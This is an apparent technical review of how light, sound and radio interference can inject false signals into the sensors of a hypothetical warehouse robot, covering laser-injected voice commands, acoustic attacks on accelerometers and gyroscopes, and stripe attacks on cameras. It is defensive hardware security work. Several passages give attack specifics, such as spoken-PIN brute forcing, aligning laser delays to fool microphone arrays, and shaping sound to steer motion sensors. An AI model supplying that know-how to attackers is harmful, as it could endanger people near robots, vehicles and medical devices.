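A false command does harm only if some other system carries it out. Sugawara and colleagues found that smart speakers refused to make purchases for unfamiliar voices but let them unlock doors. The phones and the tablet checked for the owner's voice only on the wake word, so anyone could speak the command that followed. The group also tried an online text-to-speech service, and at least one of its 18 English voices passed the wake-word check on each of the four devices. They had trained the devices on only one woman's voice, so the result doesn't show how often this would work.

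Some locks and cars required a spoken PIN, but garage door openers often did not. Amazon's Alexa allowed three wrong attempts before requiring the phone app, while with Google Assistant the check was up to the companies that made the connected products. One popular smart lock accepted PINs as short as one digit, with no limit on wrong guesses and no delay between them. The researchers wrote a program that spoke every four-digit PIN in turn. Trying all 10,000 would take 36 hours at about 13 seconds per attempt, and the door unlocked when the program reached the right one.

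A third-party service let voice commands unlock a Tesla without a PIN, but the car would not start without its key nearby, although the paper's abstract lists Tesla among the cars an attacker could unlock and start. Ford's own service required a PIN but did not limit wrong guesses. The researchers opened the Ford's doors and started its engine, which stopped as soon as they shifted out of "Park".

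None of these flaws is in the microphone, and a hidden loudspeaker could have exploited them too. If the warehouse gate asks for a spoken PIN, the reviewer should check the PIN's minimum length and the limit on wrong guesses, and remember that anyone who overhears the PIN can reuse it.

### Why light produces a voltage

Sugawara and colleagues opened one microphone to see which part responded to light. The strongest signal came from the chip, where less than 0.1 mW of light saturated the output. When they covered the chip with opaque epoxy, that signal disappeared, but light on the diaphragm still produced one, so light affected the microphone by at least two routes.

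Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues (2025), in *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena*, separated three:

- The diaphragm absorbs light, warms up and expands. If its layers expand by different amounts, it bends.
- The warm diaphragm heats the air next to it. The air expands and pushes the diaphragm, as a sound wave would.
- Light that reaches the chip frees electric charges in the silicon. They form a current, which the chip treats as part of the signal from the diaphragm.

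Heating and cooling that produce movement or sound are a photoacoustic effect. The current is a photoelectric effect. In Cyr and colleagues' model the output voltage is roughly

V ≈ G_w(w_TE + w_TD) + G_φI_φ

where w_TE is the movement from bending, w_TD the movement from heated air, and I_φ the current in the chip. G_w and G_φ are the factors by which the microphone turns movement and current into voltage. A single measurement of V can't show how much each effect contributed, so the group arranged conditions in which some of the effects were weak or absent.

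Wavelength controlled whether the laser produced a current in the chip. Light comes in packets called photons, which carry less energy at longer wavelengths. A photon needs about 1.12 electronvolts to free a charge in silicon, and photons with wavelengths above roughly 1,100 nanometers (nm) have less than that. A 1,470 nm infrared laser can therefore heat the microphone without producing a current. Air pressure controlled the strength of the push from heated air. The push is proportional to the pressure, so it should fall to about a tenth in a vacuum chamber at a tenth of normal pressure.

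| Condition | Bending | Push from heated air | Current in the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,470 nm, one-tenth of normal pressure | Present | Mostly removed | Absent |
| 1,470 nm, normal pressure | Present | Present | Absent |
| 904, 638 and 450 nm, normal pressure | Present | Present | Possible |

The group tested eight commercial microphones this way. For each, they varied the laser's brightness at a range of frequencies and recorded the strength and timing of the output. A change between the first and second conditions showed the effect of the air, and a further change in the shape of the response showed the current.

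With blue light (450 nm), heated air was the strongest cause in seven of the eight microphones, and bending was the strongest in the eighth. With near-infrared light (904 nm), current in the chip was strongest in six of the eight and produced signals between 2 and 100 times as large as the photoacoustic ones. In two of those six, the current at the usual laser power was so strong that the microphone stopped working until a few seconds after the laser was turned off. An attacker could use this effect to keep the robot from hearing a spoken "stop".

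The diaphragm absorbs most light of shorter wavelengths and heats up, while more of the infrared light passes through to the chip. In the 2020 experiment, a blue laser still had its strongest effect on the chip because Sugawara and colleagues had opened the package and aimed at the chip directly, with no diaphragm in the way. They also compared blue with red and concluded that color hardly mattered. The infrared results show that this does not hold for every wavelength, so a supplier who has tested only with visible lasers may have missed the larger response.

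The infrared results also show that light can produce a voltage directly, as well as through the heat and movement that Xiao and colleagues describe. Protecting only the diaphragm would not block the direct effect.

In *Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) instead ruled out the photoelectric effect, because a microphone and a photodiode (a component that turns light into current) produced differently shaped outputs from the same laser signal. This comparison is weaker evidence than the wavelength tests, because current in a microphone's chip passes through circuits that a bare photodiode lacks. Most of their reported attacks used blue light, for which Cyr and colleagues found little or no photoelectric contribution. The two studies agree that photoacoustic effects dominate under blue light.

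Keeping light out of the package would reduce all three causes, though a barrier to light often blocks some sound as well. Better glob top would reduce the current. Seven of the eight microphones already had it, but it left gaps or let infrared light through. The two microphones with aluminum nitride diaphragms produced much less current, probably because infrared light could not get through the diaphragm. A diaphragm with the same thermal properties throughout its thickness would bend less. Heated air is the hardest cause to address, because a microphone's diaphragm must touch the air. A larger air space behind the diaphragm would weaken the effect but also change how the microphone responds to sound. Cyr and colleagues also suggest building a small light or temperature sensor into the microphone to detect a strong beam.

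### Lighting several microphones at once

All the products in the 2020 tests had more than one microphone, and Sugawara and colleagues usually shone light on only one. The attacks worked anyway, so the products were not checking whether their microphones picked up the same signal. Adding that check looks like an easy improvement, because a narrow beam, unlike real sound, does not reach every microphone.

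The robot has four microphones and can go further by comparing arrival times. If two microphones are a distance d apart, sound from a distant source reaches one of them later by

Δt = (d cos θ)/v

where θ is the angle between the direction of the source and the line through the microphones, and v is the speed of sound. For microphones 10 cm apart, Δt is at most about 0.3 milliseconds, or nearly five samples at 16,000 samples a second. Light crosses the same 10 cm in less than a billionth of a second. A wide beam therefore produces the same signal everywhere at once, as if the sound had come from straight above a flat array.

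Shi and colleagues found that a wide beam was not enough to wake newer devices that combine several microphones. Instead, they aimed a separate laser at each microphone and gave the signals small delays to match those of a real sound. All 29 models they tested were vulnerable, including an iPhone 15. Of the 22 models with microphone arrays, 18 responded only when light hit several microphones together. They also opened a window of a Tesla Model Y by aiming lasers from outside the car at the microphones inside.

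The attackers varied how many microphones they lit on a smart speaker with six. Commands worked consistently with five or six lit. With four, commands worked only if the four were next to each other; otherwise the speaker woke up but did not carry out the command. Waking it took at least three. The speaker apparently required neighboring microphones to agree, which the attackers could achieve by lighting several at once.

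This still makes the attack much harder. Shi and colleagues needed more than 400 mW, compared with at most 60 mW in the 2020 product tests, and worked from much closer, with their drone hovering about 2.5 m from its target. They also had to aim at several small holes at once. For the warehouse gate, a rule that all four microphones must agree would stop a single narrow beam and is easy to add. But an attacker with separate lasers could satisfy the rule and fake a direction by choosing the delays between them.

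Sugawara and colleagues told Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Ford, Tesla and the microphone maker Analog Devices about their findings before publishing them in November 2019. Shi and colleagues say that the affected vendors acknowledged their attacks, and that one unnamed vendor worked with them on better protection. They also suggest that vendors strengthened some products after 2019, because three models from the earlier study needed more laser power in their tests. Differences between the two studies' lasers and methods of varying the light could also explain the increase.

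None of these laser studies covers a product released in 2025 or 2026, or cites a manufacturer's test showing that a new product resists the attack. A reviewer should therefore treat a current microphone's resistance as unknown until the supplier provides measurements.

### Questions for a microphone supplier

The company building the robot should ask these questions before buying a microphone, because it may have little chance to fix a weak one later. *MetaGuardian* (2025) notes that a filter ahead of the amplifier can reduce the effect of ultrasound, but that built-in microphones are usually closed chips, which leave no way to add one.

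1. How much audible output does ultrasound produce? A chart of the response to single tones is not enough, even if it extends beyond 20,000 Hz, because a single steady ultrasonic tone produces no audible tone. The supplier should test with ultrasound that varies in strength, at several frequencies and volumes, and report the output at both ω and 2ω.

2. Is there a filter ahead of the first amplifier, and how much does it weaken ultrasound?

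3. Which wavelengths of light did the supplier test, and at what power? The tests should include near-infrared light as well as visible colors. They should also show whether strong light silences the microphone, and how long it takes to recover.

4. What covers the chip, and does the cover block infrared light? A material can look opaque to the eye and still let infrared through. If the supplier relies on the diaphragm to block the light, its material matters for the same reason.

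5. Can the robot read each microphone separately, with all of them sampled at the same moments? Some array modules may deliver only one combined audio signal, which would prevent the robot from comparing strength and timing.

6. Will the supplier announce changes to the design? Cyr and colleagues compared two samples of each of their eight models and found only slight differences. A test of a few samples therefore gives useful evidence about a model, but the evidence may no longer apply if the supplier changes the diaphragm, the chip or the resin.

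The answers are easier to use if the supplier expresses each false signal as an equivalent sound level, the loudness of a real sound that would produce the same output. If a microphone produces 10 millivolts for each pascal of sound pressure, a beam that makes it produce 10 millivolts is equivalent to a sound of 1 pascal, or 94 decibels. Normal conversation is around 60 decibels, so the robot would receive the false command as a very loud voice. Warehouse noise would probably drown out a signal equivalent to 20 decibels. The supplier usually measures a bare microphone, but the robot's casing, mesh and port can change how much light or ultrasound gets in. The company should repeat the measurement on the finished robot, using its own speech model and the words that open the gate.

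## Checking motion sensors and wiring for sound and radio interference

The warehouse robot's IMU sits on a circuit board inside the body, with no port open to the air, but sound can still reach it through the casing and the board. The wires between the sensors and the processor can act as antennas and pick up radio waves. Either kind of interference can produce a false reading well within the normal range.

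### A mass on a spring

An accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs. When the robot speeds up, the mass lags behind, and the chip measures how far it has moved. In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues describe this with two laws of physics. Newton's second law gives the force on the mass as F = ma, and Hooke's law gives the force of the spring as F = Kd. Here m is the mass, a the acceleration, K the stiffness of the spring and d the displacement. Leaving direction aside, the two laws give

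a = Kd/m

The design fixes K and m, so the chip only needs to measure d. Anything that moves the mass, including the pressure of a sound wave, therefore changes the reading.

Most sounds move the mass very little. The exception is sound near its natural frequency, the rate at which it would swing after a knock:

f₀ = (1/2π)√(K/m)

At this frequency, each push from the sound arrives while the mass is already moving that way, so the pushes add up, as they do when someone pushes a child's swing in time. This is called resonance. Suppose the robot's accelerometer has an f₀ of 5,000 Hz. The formulas combine to d = a/(2πf₀)², so an acceleration of 1 g (9.8 m/s², the pull of gravity) moves the mass about 10 nanometers. A sound's force might move the mass only 0.1 nanometers if it were steady, but if friction is low enough for resonance to enlarge that movement a hundred times, the sound could move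 the mass as far as 1 g does.

Stiffer springs would raise the sensor's resonant frequency, f₀, perhaps above the frequencies an attacker can easily produce. But doubling f₀ makes the sensor less sensitive, because the same acceleration then moves its mass only a quarter as far.

A gyroscope measures rotation with a similar mass, which the chip keeps vibrating from side to side. When the chip turns, the Coriolis effect accelerates the mass at right angles to its vibration. This acceleration is 2ωv, where ω is the speed of rotation and v is the speed of the mass. Sound that pushes the mass in the same direction registers as rotation.

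*Injected and Delivered* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2018) reports that accelerometers typically resonate at several thousand hertz and gyroscopes above 19,000 Hz. Workers would therefore hear a loud attack on the robot's accelerometer, but probably not one on its gyroscope.

### How a fast vibration becomes a slow movement

No warehouse robot shakes 5,000 times a second, so software could easily reject such a vibration if it appeared in the readings at that speed. Aliasing can make it appear much slower. A vibration of frequency f, sampled fₛ times a second, shows up at

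|f − k·fₛ|

where k is the whole number that makes the result smallest. If sound makes the mass vibrate at 5,002 Hz and the ADC takes 1,000 samples a second, k is 5 and the output moves at |5,002 − 5 × 1,000| = 2 Hz.

The mass completes 5.002 swings between one sample and the next. The five complete swings don't appear in the samples, so the mass seems to have moved only 0.002 of a swing. After 500 samples, or half a second, these small steps add up to one full swing. The output therefore rises and falls twice a second, as if the robot were rocking.

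At exactly 5,000 Hz, every sample would measure the mass at the same point of its swing, so the sensor would output a constant false acceleration. At 5,300 Hz, the false signal would appear at 300 Hz, which is too fast to be a real movement of the robot. The dangerous frequencies are therefore close to a multiple of the sampling rate.

A filter ahead of the ADC should remove the vibration. Most of the accelerometers that Trippel and colleagues analyzed took fewer than 1,500 samples a second, so their filters should have blocked everything above 750 Hz. Most resonated above 2,500 Hz, but many still let the vibration through, probably because the resonance lay in the range where the filter only weakens a signal.

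### How clipping adds a constant false value

Even a good filter can pass a false reading if the amplifier in front of it saturates. Suppose the mass swings equally in both directions, and the signal at the amplifier runs from +4 g to −4 g, with an average of zero. If the amplifier can follow the signal up to +4 g but only down to −2 g, it cuts off the bottom of every swing, and the average of its output is about +0.44 g.

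The filter then removes the fast vibration but leaves the average, because a motion sensor must report constant acceleration. The robot therefore receives a steady reading of 0.44 g while standing still. If the amplifier clipped both sides of the signal equally, the average would stay at zero.

A louder sound causes more clipping and a larger false value, so an attacker could shape the reading by changing the volume. The sampling rate no longer matters, since the false signal already changes slowly when it reaches the ADC.

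### Twenty accelerometers, a toy car and a fitness tracker

Trippel and colleagues tested two samples each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. They placed a loudspeaker 10 cm above each sensor, played tones from 2,000 to 30,000 Hz at about 110 decibels, and took 256 readings at each frequency. They looked for a larger spread in the readings, which indicated a fluctuating false output, and for a shifted average, which indicated a constant one. They counted only changes of at least 0.1 g.

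Fifteen of the 20 models (75%) gave fluctuating false output, and 13 (65%) gave constant false output. Eleven did both and three did neither. The two samples of each model behaved alike, so an attacker could buy a sensor and study it to learn how to attack another of the same model. Most of the unaffected sensors were larger than the affected ones.

The errors counted in these percentages vary widely in size. The largest false reading was 7.9 g in one sensor model and 0.13 g in another. Small errors are not necessarily safer. A false reading of 0.1 g is about 1 m/s², half the warehouse robot's maximum acceleration, so a range check would accept it. If the software added it up for one second without correction, its speed estimate would be off by about 1 m/s.

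The distance matters when judging the results, because in open air a small source that produces 110 decibels at 10 cm produces only about 90 at 1 m. Most of the resonances in *WALNUT* were at audible frequencies, although *Sensor Security* (Barua and Al Faruque, 2022) lists the attack as ultrasound.

The group then attacked two finished products. One was a phone running an app that drives a toy car based on the phone's tilt. A sound file played through the phone's own speaker made the car go forward, stop and reverse while the phone stayed still, but did not steer it left or right. Android normally keeps apps from interfering with each other, but here an app that could only play sound changed the readings another app relied on.

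The other product was a fitness tracker, which counts steps from acceleration. Sound at the resonant frequency added 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes. The experimenters did not have to shape the signal, because the tracker counted a simple fluctuation as steps.

A device's casing can change how large the false readings are. The same accelerometer model resonated at nearly the same frequencies inside two different phones, but the largest false reading was 2 g in one and 0.4 g in the other. A supplier's measurement of the bare chip would not have shown this difference.

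### Gyroscopes on drones

*Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, by Son, Shin and colleagues, tested 15 gyroscope models two years before *WALNUT*, also with a loudspeaker 10 cm away. Seven of them resonated. In the worst case, the readings spread about 31 times as widely as in silence.

For five of the other eight models, the experimenters could not find the resonant frequency listed in the manufacturer's datasheet. Some of the listed frequencies were above their 30,000 Hz limit, and the experimenters suspected that their steps of 100 Hz, later 50 Hz, were too coarse. A sweep that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a gyroscope is safe.

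Researchers built two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes and fixed a small speaker 10 cm above each sensor. One drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its software used the gyroscope's raw readings without checking or filtering them, and the commands to the rotors jumped between their highest and lowest values. In a simulation, 37% of the recorded disturbance was enough to cause this.

The other drone kept flying. Its gyroscope resonated only for turns about the vertical axis, and the drone also had a magnetometer, which finds the heading from the Earth's magnetic field. This is little reassurance about the hypothetical warehouse robot, which constantly turns about the vertical axis, relies on the gyroscope's reading of those turns to steer, and has no magnetometer.

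Son and colleagues also calculated that the attack could work from about 37 m with a loudspeaker that produces 140 decibels at 1 m, but they did not test this. The calculation accounts only for the sound weakening as it spreads out, and aiming at a flying drone would make the attack harder.

### Holding control for longer

Making a drone crash takes much less control than making a robot turn in a chosen direction. In the *WALNUT* tests, an attacker who relied on aliasing could choose the output of the digital accelerometers for only one or two seconds. With some analog accelerometers, connected to more accurate ADCs, control lasted for tens of seconds. A better clock therefore helped the attacker. (Where clipping produced the false value, Trippel and colleagues describe the control as indefinite.)

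Tu and colleagues showed why a slightly irregular clock makes such a difference. If the sampling rate changes by Δ, the frequency of the false signal changes by k times as much. In the example of the 5,002 Hz vibration, k is 5:

| Samples per second | Frequency of the false signal |
|---|---|
| 999.6 | 4 Hz |
| 1,000 | 2 Hz |
| 1,000.4 | 0 Hz (constant) |

Gyroscopes resonate at higher frequencies, so k is larger. For a 20,000 Hz tone and 200 samples a second, k is 100, and changing the sampling rate by 0.01 samples a second shifts the false signal's frequency by 1 Hz. So an attacker who aims for a constant false rotation soon gets a slow wobble instead.

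A false rotation reading that simply oscillates causes only a limited error in the robot's heading estimate. Suppose the false reading follows A sin(2πεt), where A is its peak rate and ε its frequency. The software adds up rotation over time to find the heading, so the positive and negative halves of each cycle cancel. With a peak of 10° per second and a frequency of 2 Hz, the heading estimate would swing by about 1.6° and return to where it started.

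Tu and colleagues found two ways to prevent the cancellation. One was to weaken the sound during the unwanted half of each cycle, which leaves an average false rotation of up to A/π. The other was to change the sound's frequency at the right moment, so that the false signal reversed direction before it changed sign, which gives 2A/π. For the robot, these averages are about 3.2° and 6.4° per second. After a minute, its heading estimate would be wrong by about 190° or 380°, even though every reading stayed far below the robot's top turning speed of 90° per second.

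Tu and colleagues tested 25 devices and found that 23 responded to sound. Sound made a phone lying still register a turn of 1,008° in about 25 seconds. They could steer the behavior of 17 devices, including balancing scooters, whose motors they drove in a chosen direction with the wheels lifted off the ground. They also misled a phone's navigation app.

The attackers could not read the sensors, so they watched how the device moved and adjusted the sound by hand. They usually needed 10 to 60 seconds to gain control. A robot that reacts visibly to every false reading therefore gives an attacker useful feedback. The range of nearly 8 m for sound attacks on motion sensors is the farthest distance at which they saw any effect, and they estimated that control required a half or a third of that distance.

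Other sensors with small moving parts can resonate. Barua and Al Faruque describe an attack that uses sound against the pressure sensors in hospital isolation rooms, where low pressure keeps contaminated air from flowing out.

A robot already in service is hard to protect. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) classifies shielding, circuit changes and changes to the sampling rate as remedies that need new hardware. A software update can add randomized sampling, but only if the software controls when the ADC takes its samples.

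### Wires as antennas

Electromagnetic interference (EMI) enters a robot mainly through its conductors. A changing electromagnetic field pushes charges back and forth in any metal, which produces a voltage. Xiao and colleagues note that the effect is strongest when the conductor is about a quarter of a wavelength long. For a conductor of length L, this happens at a frequency of c/(4L), where c is the speed of light. The lengths below are for the invented robot, and real cables respond at somewhat lower frequencies.

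| Conductor | Length | Strongest response near |
|---|---|---|
| Cable to a wheel encoder | 1 m | 75 MHz |
| Wire from a microphone | 10 cm | 750 MHz |
| Track on a circuit board | 1 cm | 7,500 MHz |
| Conductor inside a MEMS chip | 0.1 mm | 750,000 MHz |

The last row suggests why radio interference rarely succeeds against MEMS parts themselves. Xiao and colleagues suppose that waves can affect the structures inside a chip efficiently only if their wavelength is about the size of those structures, which means terahertz waves or infrared light. They did not test this explanation. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite research consistent with this, which says that chips in general are so small that their internal wiring picks up negligible interference at frequencies up to several gigahertz. They still list radio attacks on fully integrated digital sensors as an open question.

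An IMU with its ADC on the same chip is therefore probably more exposed to sound than to radio. The robot's analog sensors send weak signals along centimeters or meters of wire, and a resistant transducer does not protect that wire.

Radiation can enter a device through back-door or front-door coupling. In back-door coupling, it enters through gaps in a shield or through wiring that should have no contact with the outside. In front-door coupling, it enters through a part that has to connect with the outside, such as a headphone cable that doubles as a radio antenna, so a shield cannot block it without disabling that part.

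### Heart devices and headsets

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen's survey gives the conditions of Foo Kune and colleagues' *Ghost Talk* tests from 2013.

Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators sense the heartbeat through wires called leads. The researchers sent radio signals of at most 10 watts, at the frequencies the devices work with, and the leads picked them up as if they came from a heart. The false signals could stop a pacemaker's pulses or make a defibrillator give a shock. This worked from up to 1.67 m in open air. The range fell below 10 cm when the devices were in salt water, which imitates the human body and so better indicates the danger for a patient.

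The amplifier did not have to convert these signals, because they already resembled the heartbeat signal the device has to measure. For the same reason, a filter that removed them would also remove the heartbeat signal.

The microphone tests used much higher frequencies, in the hundreds of megahertz. Wires inside a webcam and a Bluetooth headset picked up the signal, and nonlinearity in the amplifier turned it into sound. The transmitter worked from up to 1 m away with an output of only 80 milliwatts. The false sound drowned out real conversation on the headset, and a music recognition service identified the injected song. Automated telephone menus accepted injected tones as key presses.

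Kasmi and Lopes Esteves later sent voice commands by radio to phones with headphones plugged in. They needed 40 watts at 2 m and 200 watts at 4 m. The field at the phone was 25 to 30 volts per meter, close to the safety limit for people and roughly ten times the 3 volts per meter that the standard required the phone to withstand. A certificate of electromagnetic compatibility shows that a product passed such a test, but it is little evidence that the product can withstand fields this strong.

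Ordinary equipment can exceed the 3-volt level as well. In open space, the field at a distance of r meters from a simple antenna is about

E = √(30P)/r

where P is the power in watts. A 5-watt handheld radio produces more than 3 volts per meter within about 4 m. If the warehouse staff carry such radios, the robot will regularly meet stronger fields than those in the test, with no attacker involved.

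### False temperatures and false touches

A radio wave can also shift the reading of a slowly changing quantity such as temperature. As with ultrasound, the amplifier's squared term adds a constant to the output. A temperature sensor's signal is a constant or slowly changing voltage, so the added constant looks like a change in temperature.

*Trick or Heat*, a later study by Tu and others that Giechaskiel and Rasmussen summarize, used this effect to change the temperature readings of newborn incubators, soldering irons and 3D printers. A 3.2-watt source shifted the readings by at least 0.5 °C from up to 6 m away. In one experiment, the signal passed through a thick wall and raised an incubator's skin temperature reading by 3.4 °C or lowered it by 4.5 °C, depending on the frequency. An incubator that acted on the lowered reading could overheat the baby. Errors of this size can pass a range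 check, unlike the reading below absolute zero in the earlier thermocouple demonstration.

Touchscreens detect a finger by the small change in capacitance it causes in a grid of electrodes. Interference that reaches the electrodes can imitate this change, making the screen register a false touch. Xiao and colleagues describe such attacks through the air and through a power cable. Most attacks through the air worked only within about 10 cm, while those along a cable reached a few meters. If the warehouse used a touchscreen at the packing bench to confirm the order to open the gate, a false touch could confirm it.

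The robot's wheel encoders measure magnetic fields, which an attacker can also apply directly. Shoukry and others placed a magnetic source very close to a car's wheel speed sensor and changed the speed it reported. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen classify this as an in-band attack, since the sensor is meant to detect magnetic fields.

Even when a robot's sensor readings are correct, interference in its wiring can make it move wrongly. Selvaraj and others turned a servo, a motor that moves to a commanded position, by inducing a voltage in its control wire. They needed a 50-watt amplifier and had to wrap the wire around their coil, so the test is stronger evidence that such an attack is possible than that it is practical.

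### Interference through the power cable

A signal that travels along a cable loses much less strength than one that spreads through the air. Lopes Esteves and Kasmi injected voice commands into the mains wiring of a room where a phone was charging. The interference passed through the charger and reached the phone's audio circuit, which lay close to the charging port. Half a watt was enough from up to 10 m away, whereas the same researchers had needed 40 watts to cover 2 m over the air.

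Xiao and colleagues describe two ways that interference in the cable can alter the reading. In one, it makes the supply voltage fluctuate, and the sensor's circuits respond. In the other, it enters through the ground line, the conductor that serves as zero volts for the whole device. Many amplifiers measure the difference between two wires, so a disturbance that raises both equally would cancel out if the two sides were identical. They never quite are, so with 1 volt of interference and a 1% mismatch, 10 millivolts remain. In the earlier microphone example, that was equivalent to a sound of 94 decibels.

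Interference on a shared supply also breaks the assumption that sensor errors are independent. Suppose the robot has two encoders on each wheel and the software accepts a speed when both agree. This check would catch one broken encoder, but if interference makes both read 0.3 m/s too low, they still agree and the software accepts the wrong speed. Averaging the two readings doesn't reduce the error. Different kinds of sensors are likely to respond differently to the same disturbance, so using them makes false agreement less likely but does not rule it out.

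The invented robot is most exposed to this route at its charging dock, where a cable connects it to the warehouse mains and to all the other equipment plugged into them. When the robot runs on battery power, interference has to enter through the air or start inside the robot.

In Xiao and colleagues' 2026 ratings of published attacks, radio attacks through the air mostly had short ranges and needed expensive, bulky equipment, while some attacks through power cables worked from more than 10 m away. Both kinds usually required the attacker to know which frequencies affect the target. The review also raises two possibilities for further research. Sound might disturb the MEMS oscillators that some devices use as clocks, which could affect the timing of every sample, and an attacker who controlled a robot's motors might use their noise to interfere with its motion sensors.

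### What to measure on the robot

The company should ask the IMU supplier for the resonant frequencies of each accelerometer and gyroscope axis, the sampling rate and the filter settings. It should then repeat the sound test on the finished robot while it stands still, using the robot's own loudspeaker as one of the sources. The engineers need to record the average of the readings as well as the spread, because a constant false value can leave the spread unchanged. They should also test in small frequency steps and sample the output for several minutes at the worst frequencies, since a slow drift in the clock can turn a harmless oscillation in the readings into a steady error.

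To check the wiring, the engineers can start by listing every conductor that carries an analog signal, its length, and whether any part runs outside a shield. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen report that, without detailed tests, nobody can reliably predict how such wiring will respond. The engineers should therefore expose the robot to radio fields at least as strong as those from the handsets in the warehouse, and inject interference into the charging cable under controlled conditions. If they log all sensors at once during the cable test, they can see which readings shift together and correct the list of sensors that the design treats as independent.

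## Checking cameras and distance sensors for light, sound and interference

The warehouse robot uses its camera and its laser distance sensor to avoid driving into people. Both need light from outside, so the engineers can't seal them off as they could an IMU. The camera also contains wires, which pick up radio interference, and a small motion sensor, which picks up sound.

### What each part of a camera lets in

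A camera's lens focuses the scene on an image sensor, a chip with millions of pixels. In each pixel, a filter passes mainly red, green or blue light to a photodiode, which turns the light into electric charge. The chip measures the pixels one row at a time and sends the numbers over a short data link to an image processor, which produces the finished picture.

| Part | Normal job | False input |
|---|---|---|
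| Lens | Focuses the scene | Stray reflections, a picture projected onto the lens, or an extra lens in front of it |
| Pixels | Turn light into charge | A beam too bright to measure |
| Row-by-row readout | Measures and digitizes each row in turn | Flickering light, or radio interference in the analog circuits |
| Data link | Carries the rows to the image processor | Radio interference that corrupts rows |
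| Image processor | Works out the full colors | Frames with missing or outdated rows |
| Stabilizer | Cancels shaking | Sound that disturbs its motion sensor |

*GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) covers attacks on the data link and lists earlier ones on the lens, pixels, readout and stabilizer. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of sensor attacks on robots, includes the projected picture. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the extra lens, which magnifies or shrinks part of the image. If the robot's software judges distance by apparent size, a person who looks 20% smaller seems 25% farther away.

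### A beam too bright to measure

A pixel saturates when it holds as much charge as it can. Suppose the robot's camera gives each pixel a value from 0 to 255. A worker's vest would normally produce 180 and the wall behind it 90. If a laser adds 300 to both, the values should be 480 and 390, but the camera outputs 255 for each. The worker's outline disappears, and no later processing of that frame can restore it.

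An attacker needs little knowledge to blind a sensor with light, because every optical sensor can saturate. Xiao and colleagues found demonstrations from more than 10 m away, and some used hand-held equipment that cost less than $100. Keeping the beam on a small lens from far away is harder and often requires a fixed mount, so a robot is easier to blind when it stands still.

Blinding is a form of jamming. It leaves a large white area in the image, which software can find by counting the pixels at their maximum value. Low sun through the loading door can have the same effect without an attacker. In both cases the robot cannot see part of the floor, and the software must not treat that part as empty.

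### Colored stripes from flickering light

Most cameras in consumer products use CMOS image sensors, and many of these have a rolling shutter, which exposes each row slightly later than the one above it. If the light changes quickly, different rows record different amounts of it. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains how flickering light produces stripes of different shades in the image.

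Row number r starts collecting light at time rΔ, where Δ is the delay between rows, and continues for an exposure time T. The amount it collects is

E(r) = ∫ L(t) dt, from t = rΔ to t = rΔ + T

where L(t) is the brightness of the light at time t. Suppose the robot's camera has 1,000 rows, with a delay of 20 microseconds between them and an exposure time of 1 millisecond. A lamp that is on for 5 milliseconds and off for 5 milliseconds then produces alternating bright and dark bands, each about 250 rows high.

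With a 10-millisecond exposure, every row would collect light for exactly one full cycle of the lamp, so all rows would receive the same amount and the bands would disappear. Cameras use short exposures in bright surroundings, so a test in a dim laboratory may miss bands that appear in daylight.

A flickering colored laser pointed at the camera adds its color only to the rows exposed while it is on. In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used this effect to place a colored stripe over the image of a traffic light, which could make software identify a red light as green or a green light as red. The attack worked over successive frames against a moving vehicle from more than 40 m away. Mistaking red for green could send a car through a red light, and mistaking green for red could make it brake suddenly.

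Stripes that drift up or down the image are a useful warning sign, but an attacker can hold them still by matching the flicker to the camera's timing. Ordinary LED lamps that flicker with the mains supply can also cause stripes, so the engineers should first check for stripes under the warehouse's own lighting.

Yan, Xu and colleagues propose redesigning the rolling shutter. A global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, would also prevent these stripes, but a flickering light could still change the brightness or color of a whole frame.

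### Rows that go missing on the data link

Purple stripes had appeared in pictures from phones, webcams and small computers for almost a decade before Jiang and colleagues explained them. People suspected electromagnetic interference because the stripes appeared without any unusual light. The researchers reproduced the stripes on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, by exposing the cable between its camera and processor to interference.

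The link cancels interference by measuring the difference between two wires, but strong interference affected the two wires unequally and corrupted some rows. The board's hardware detected these errors and discarded the damaged rows, but then wrote the next good row into the gap.

One missing row can change the colors of everything below it because of the way the color filters alternate:

| Position in the image | Filters expected | Filters of the row received after row 2 is lost |
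|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blue, green, blue, green | Blue, green, blue, green (row 1) |
| 2 | Green, red, green, red | Blue, green, blue, green (row 3) |
| 3 | Blue, green, blue, green | Green, red, green, red (row 4) |

The image processor now treats green measurements as red or blue, and red and blue measurements as green. Green values are usually the highest, so the picture turns purple below the missing row. If another row goes missing farther down, the order becomes correct again, leaving a purple stripe. Losing two neighboring rows doesn't shift the colors this way. Gray, white and black objects keep their colors because their red, green and blue values are equal, so a test scene of gray shelves and white walls could hide the problem.

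The missing rows also leave the frame too short. The board did not clear its image memory between frames, so the last rows of the new picture still contained data from the previous one. If the interference also destroyed the marker for the end of a frame, rows from the next frame could appear instead. Only part of the picture then violates the timeliness assumption. At 30 frames a second and 1.5 m/s, the robot moves 5 cm between frames, so the join between rows from different frames may be hard to notice.

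Jiang and colleagues produced these effects on eight camera systems in their original casings, including dashboard cameras and a phone. The maximum distance was between 15 and 82 mm for seven of the systems and 30 cm for the eighth. An attacker would have to place a device on or beside the camera, but the researchers built a small device for less than $40.

They then pointed three of the cameras at a monitor showing 100 driving scenes and ran four object detectors on the images. A single stripe caused at least one object to disappear, appear or be misidentified in 82.7% to 98.5% of attempts, depending on the detector. On average, the stripe hid an object in 77.2% of attempts and made the detector mistake one object for another in 27.8%. These rates include errors on any object, so an attacker who needed to hide one particular person would probably succeed less often.

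On this board, a status register recorded the errors, but the system passed on the damaged frame as complete. The company building the robot should ask whether its camera software reads such error reports and what it does with the affected frame.

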